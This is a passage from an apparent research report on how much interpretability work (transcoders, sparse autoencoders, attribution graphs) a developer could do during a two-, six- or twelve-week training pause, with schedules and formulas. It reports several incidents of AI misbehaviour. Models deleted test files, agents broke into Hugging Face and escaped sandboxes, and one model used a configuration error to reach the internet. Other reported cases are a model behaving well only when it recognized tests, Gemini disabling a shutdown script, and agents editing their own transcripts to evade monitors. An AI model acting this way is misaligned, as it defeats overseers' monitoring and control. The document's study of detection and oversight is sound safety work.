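The most informative of these results came from narrow questions about particular episodes, such as whether features for manipulation were active while the model erased its code. Researchers could answer that with a few features at one layer, and none of these results came from a full map of a model's computation. Testing a feature's effect on a behaviour was also manageable, because researchers could cut the transcript just before the action and continue it many times.

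The closest example to a map is the attribution graph described earlier, which covered only one answer, Claude Opus 4.6's 491. A similar graph might show whether features related to the grader contributed to the decision to delete the test file, a question the Mythos Preview researchers left open.

Broader questions mostly went unanswered. The researchers could not trace the effects of Mythos Preview's post-training to particular internal representations, and Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. None of these methods provided dependable reassurance either. The first check of Mythos Preview found no coherent misaligned goals, but dozens of significant incidents followed in internal use. Anthropic also reports that its audits before the release of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the PyPI incident, because it had never tested a cybersecurity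 exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being simulated or real.

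## What fits into two, six and twelve weeks

Under the schedule below, a developer with working software but no dictionary could have transcoders for every layer of the example model in about 12 days. Its findings after that would depend mainly on how many people could read and test graphs.

### The length of actual pauses

In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped developing its unreleased model Astra for two weeks. Ruwitch reported in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development* that the company was expanding its monitoring and rebuilding its research environments so that agents could not escape. Mia Glaese, who oversees OpenAI's model evaluations, called the work "an all-hands-on-deck effort".

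OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments. They found unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

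Anthropic's delay is longer. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Barkha Mathur) reports that the company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that the company will review its progress in January and may extend the delay. Another six weeks would bring it to at least twelve, which neither company's pause had reached by early December 2026.

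Shorter gaps may become routine. *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone* (Mathur, 2026) mentions a 14-day experimental window at Anthropic before the company uses a new model for research on making models more capable.

None of these accounts mentions training a dictionary. The time went mostly into containment, monitoring and security, and Anthropic's delay concerns a model that does not exist yet. The pauses show how long a developer might be willing to wait, but not what it could learn from interpretability tools in that time.

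### A schedule for the example model

The schedule assumes that the developer has 1,000 GPUs, 20 experienced analysts and storage that can write 100 GB per second, and that it trains ordinary transcoders, one per layer, with 30 million features in total. It also assumes that training takes five times as long as the half-of-peak formula predicts, since the published runs took between 3 and 14 times as long.

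| Stage | Time | Basis | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 16 billion tokens at every layer | 3.2 days | Calculated from 28 PB of data and the assumed storage speed | Faster storage |
| Trial run | 2 days | Assumed | Settings tested before the pause |
| Main run | 4.8 days | Calculated from 23,000 GPU-hours, with the assumed slowdown and number of GPUs | More GPUs |
| Label the features in the chosen graphs | 2 days | Assumed | More GPUs, up to a point |
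| Read four graphs to get one good explanation | 8 analyst-hours | Sourced: up to two hours per graph, one success in four | More analysts |
| Test that explanation | 8 analyst-hours | Assumed | More analysts |

The first four stages mostly have to happen in order, because the main run needs settings from the trial run and labelling needs a trained dictionary. Some overlap is possible, since the trial run needs only a small sample of the recording and a team can label the transcoders for one layer while those for other layers are still training. Reading and testing are easier to divide among analysts, who can each test an explanation as soon as it is ready.

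This schedule assumes the quicker, less thorough shuffle used for Gemma Scope, because Anthropic's four-pass method would take 26 days (calculated) at a combined 100 GB per second.

Two formulas turn these stages into a result. The dictionary is ready and labelled on day

$$D = D_0 + \frac{V}{B} + (1+f)\,\frac{sC}{24N}$$

where $D_0$ is the four days for the trial run and labelling, $V$ is the amount of data, $B$ is the amount that the storage accepts per day, $f$ is the number of failed main runs, $s$ is the slowdown, $C$ is the training cost in GPU-hours by the formula, and $N$ is the number of GPUs. In a pause of $W$ weeks, $A$ analysts who need $h$ hours per tested explanation can then produce

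$$E = \frac{40A}{h}\left(W - \frac{D}{7}\right)$$

With the values in the table, $D$ is 12 days and $h$ is 16 hours. Twenty analysts would produce 50 tested explanations a week.

That rate is for short prompts. Explaining something an agent did late in a long transcript would probably take several times as long, so the counts below are best read as upper limits.

### Three starting points

The next table applies the formulas to three developers to calculate the counts and the days on which transcoders are ready. The calculations also assume that a developer with no pipeline (the software for recording, training and building graphs) needs four weeks to write it, and that a developer with a dictionary for a recent snapshot needs four days to update it and check its labels.

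| Starting point | Two weeks | Six weeks | Twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pipeline | Reruns of edited transcripts, steering directions, perhaps a recording of one layer | Transcoders ready on day 40, about 15 tested explanations | About 315 tested explanations |
| Pipeline, but no dictionary for this model | One-layer SAE in the first week, transcoders ready on day 12, about 15 tested explanations | About 215 tested explanations | About 515 tested explanations, or fewer and a CLT if several thousand GPUs are free |
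| Dictionary for a recent snapshot | About 70 tested explanations | About 270 tested explanations | About 570 tested explanations |

Preparation matters most in a short pause. In two weeks, a developer with a recent dictionary gets almost five times as many explanations as one with only the pipeline. By the twelfth week, the difference is about 10%.

The four-week estimate for building a pipeline is the least certain figure here, because Goodfire reports how fast its recording system ran but not how long it took to build. Its engineers did limit the work. For example, they left out support for CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up text generation, because they only needed to read finished text. A developer starting from nothing should narrow the task in the same way, and could have a one-layer SAE well before it had attribution graphs.

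Analysts can do useful work during the twelve days before the first transcoder graph. From the first day they can read transcripts, edit them and rerun the model, and soon afterwards they can test steering directions. The table doesn't include what they find during this period.

Each graph explains one output token. The 10,000 transcripts assumed for the recording contain 500 million tokens, so even 570 graphs, the largest number in the table, would explain only about one token in a million (calculated). A schedule of this kind can produce a few hundred well-chosen findings, but not an understanding of the whole model.

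### What changes the result most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the developer with a pipeline but no dictionary in a six-week pause. The first column lists the assumptions, and the other two show calculated results.

| Change | Dictionary ready on day | Tested explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 215 |
| 10,000 GPUs instead of 1,000 | 8 | 245 |
| 250 GPUs | 26 | 110 |
| One failed main run | 17 | 180 |
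| Three failed main runs | 26 | 110 |
| Storage at 20 GB per second | 25 | 120 |
| 10 analysts instead of 20 | 12 | 105 |
| 40 analysts | 12 | 430 |
| A 40-hour week to test each explanation | 12 | 70 |
| No pipeline | 40 | 15 |

Doubling the number of analysts would double the number of explanations, while using ten times as many GPUs would add only about 15%. Too few GPUs can still make the schedule impossible to meet, since the main run alone would take 48 days on 100 GPUs.

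Extra GPUs are more valuable for limiting the time lost to failed runs. Each failed run wastes almost five days on 1,000 GPUs, but half a day on 10,000. The formula excludes the time engineers spend finding out why a run failed, which extra GPUs would not shorten much.

The choice of tool also depends on the number of GPUs. With the same slowdown, the CLT with 30 million features would take 77 days on 1,000 GPUs, which would not quite have enough memory to hold it at full precision. On 10,000 GPUs it would take about eight days, and the developer could finish labelling it soon after the second week.

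The analysts' speed is the least well-supported assumption. It combines one group's estimate of reading time, another group's success rate, and a guess about testing time. The first two come from short prompts. Language models that annotate graphs could make reading faster. If they halved the reading time, 20 analysts would still produce only about 285 explanations in six weeks instead of 215, because each explanation would still take a day to test.

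### Whether a pause frees enough computing

When the developer pauses training, thousands of GPUs become available to the investigators. This solves the computing problem only if the job fits on the cluster, nobody else needs it, and engineers are free to run the job.

A large cluster has enough memory but may not have enough storage. Ten thousand H100s have 800 TB of memory, almost ten times what the example CLT needs. Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text would fill about 62 TB of storage at an assumed 4 bytes per token, while the activations for the transcoders would fill 28 PB, about 450 times as much. A cluster built for training also has storage for snapshots of the model, but the developer should check whether it can hold the activations and write them quickly enough.

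During an investigation, the GPUs may also be needed for containment tests, reruns of suspect transcripts, and training for other models that the pause does not cover. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes its containment tests as "high-compute red-teaming" and says the company used its strongest models for them.

A strict pause could also prevent a developer from recording activations, because recording requires running the model. OpenAI's September pause covered internal use of its frontier models as well as training. Recording is much safer than letting an agent work, because the model only reads finished text and has no tools. A developer could reasonably exempt it, but someone would have to approve the exemption. The activations might also have to stay inside a secure cluster, where an investigator would need petabytes of storage. Anthropic has set up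 highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Barkha Mathur.

The evidence is mixed on whether enough engineers would be available. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. These people know how to run large training jobs and inference servers, which recording and dictionary training require. But Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and was replacing outside software with its own. Engineers doing that work are not available for interpretability.

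A freed cluster would still let the developer repeat failed runs quickly and train a CLT within a six-week pause. But it would not provide more people who can read a graph, and the earlier sensitivity table suggests that the number of such people would be the tighter limit once about 1,000 GPUs are available.

### A broad map or narrow questions

Researchers disagree about how to spend the analysts' time. Some want a broad map of the model, because investigators who suspect misalignment may not know what they are looking for. Others would start with a specific question and use the simplest tool that can answer it.

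#### The case for a map

In April 2025, Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* made an influential case for looking at the model as a whole. It argued that training might produce an unintended tendency to deceive people, and that developers need to see inside the model because a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence about its motives. Amodei hoped for a check-up, like a brain scan, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive people or seek power.

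He also said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but saw the work as urgent because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

A complete map of a model's features would be very large. Researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei wrote that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If a developer trained transcoders with a billion features on the example model, using the same 16 billion tokens, the main run would take about 16 days on 10,000 GPUs. Labelling the features and testing the labels would cost about $23.5 million at the 2026 rate. Both figures are calculated rather than measured. A large developer could pay for both steps and finish them within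 a six-week pause.

The result would be an index of concepts, many with doubtful labels, that did not yet explain anything the model did. The same twenty analysts would still have to choose which entries to investigate. The index would also be incomplete, because transcoders leave out attention.

The 2027 goal also looks distant. In the 2026 audits of the misaligned Haiku, an automated investigator without the relevant training data found the hidden motive in at most 15% of attempts.

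#### The case for simple tools

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with a concrete task that shows whether the work is succeeding, then spending a few days on the easiest methods, such as prompting, steering and probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), before trying anything more elaborate.

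One example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model recognized the tests and behaved well. When the researchers subtracted a steering direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not do better than simple steering, despite the work that went into developing them.

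Another investigation needed no access to the model's internals. Google DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which could look like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Training a dictionary first might have added weeks to the investigation.

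Nanda and colleagues consider SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, but when the question is already clear, they think a team does better by building a dataset to answer it. They also say that attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has trained CLTs. This advice fits the schedule well, since training the dictionary causes most of the delay.

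The team tries to get a good sign within two weeks that a research direction is working, and drops it otherwise. They recommend extending an unsuccessful exploration only once. These time limits are about the length of a short pause.

#### Replies

One commenter objected that choosing projects this way discourages important discoveries, which often come from curiosity and have no obvious use at first. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, and they report disagreement within their team. But they argue that more researchers already follow their curiosity than the results justify.

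The objection applies more strongly to a policy for the whole field than to a six-week plan. An investigator in a pause needs to learn something about one model to inform a decision, and a theory that becomes useful ten years later will not help with that.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later reply, argues that measuring everything by practical tasks crowds out understanding. Interpretability methods take more effort than prompting, but the task compares them only by results, so methods survive because they score well, not because they explain the model. The reply cites NLAs as failing on both counts, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and the explanation may be invented. It advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

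A developer cannot easily make that choice during a pause. It might use a poorly understood tool to find a suspicious episode, then need to explain the episode before deciding whether to resume. Still, the reply identifies a danger that Nanda and colleagues themselves warn about, which is that a lie detector could pass its test by catching only explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception. Investigators who keep only the tools that work on known cases may lose the ones that would have found an unfamiliar case.

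#### Anthropic's change of priorities

Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed direction. For years its main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that the model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

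Lindsey gives several reasons. Recent incidents created demand for investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

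This makes the simplest tools less dependable. Reading Gemini's reasoning worked in the shutdown example because the confusion was visible there. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day earlier. But Henry points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that the agents were trying to edit their own transcripts, and he argues for sensors that also read the model's activations. He also quotes the DeepMind team's admission that most existing techniques struggle with large models, agents and long reasoning, so such a sensor may not be ready when a developer needs it.

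#### How to divide a pause

The two approaches compete for analysts more than for computing. A dictionary can train in the background while people read transcripts, rerun the model and test steering directions. In a two-week pause, a developer without a dictionary should put nearly all its analysts on narrow questions, because a broad map would be finished too late to use. In a six-week pause, the developer could start recording on the first day and determine around day 12, when the transcoders are ready, which questions the simpler methods haven't answered.

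A modest broad search would be worth running early if the developer has no suspicious episode to start from, for example if it paused because a model of the same kind misbehaved at another company. Simple tools work on specific questions, and whether anything is wrong at all is too broad a question for them. The search could, for example, use an SAE on one layer and a comparison with an older snapshot to find features that are new or unusually active. Each candidate would give the analysts a narrow question to test, and they could test about fifty simple ones a week at the assumed rate.
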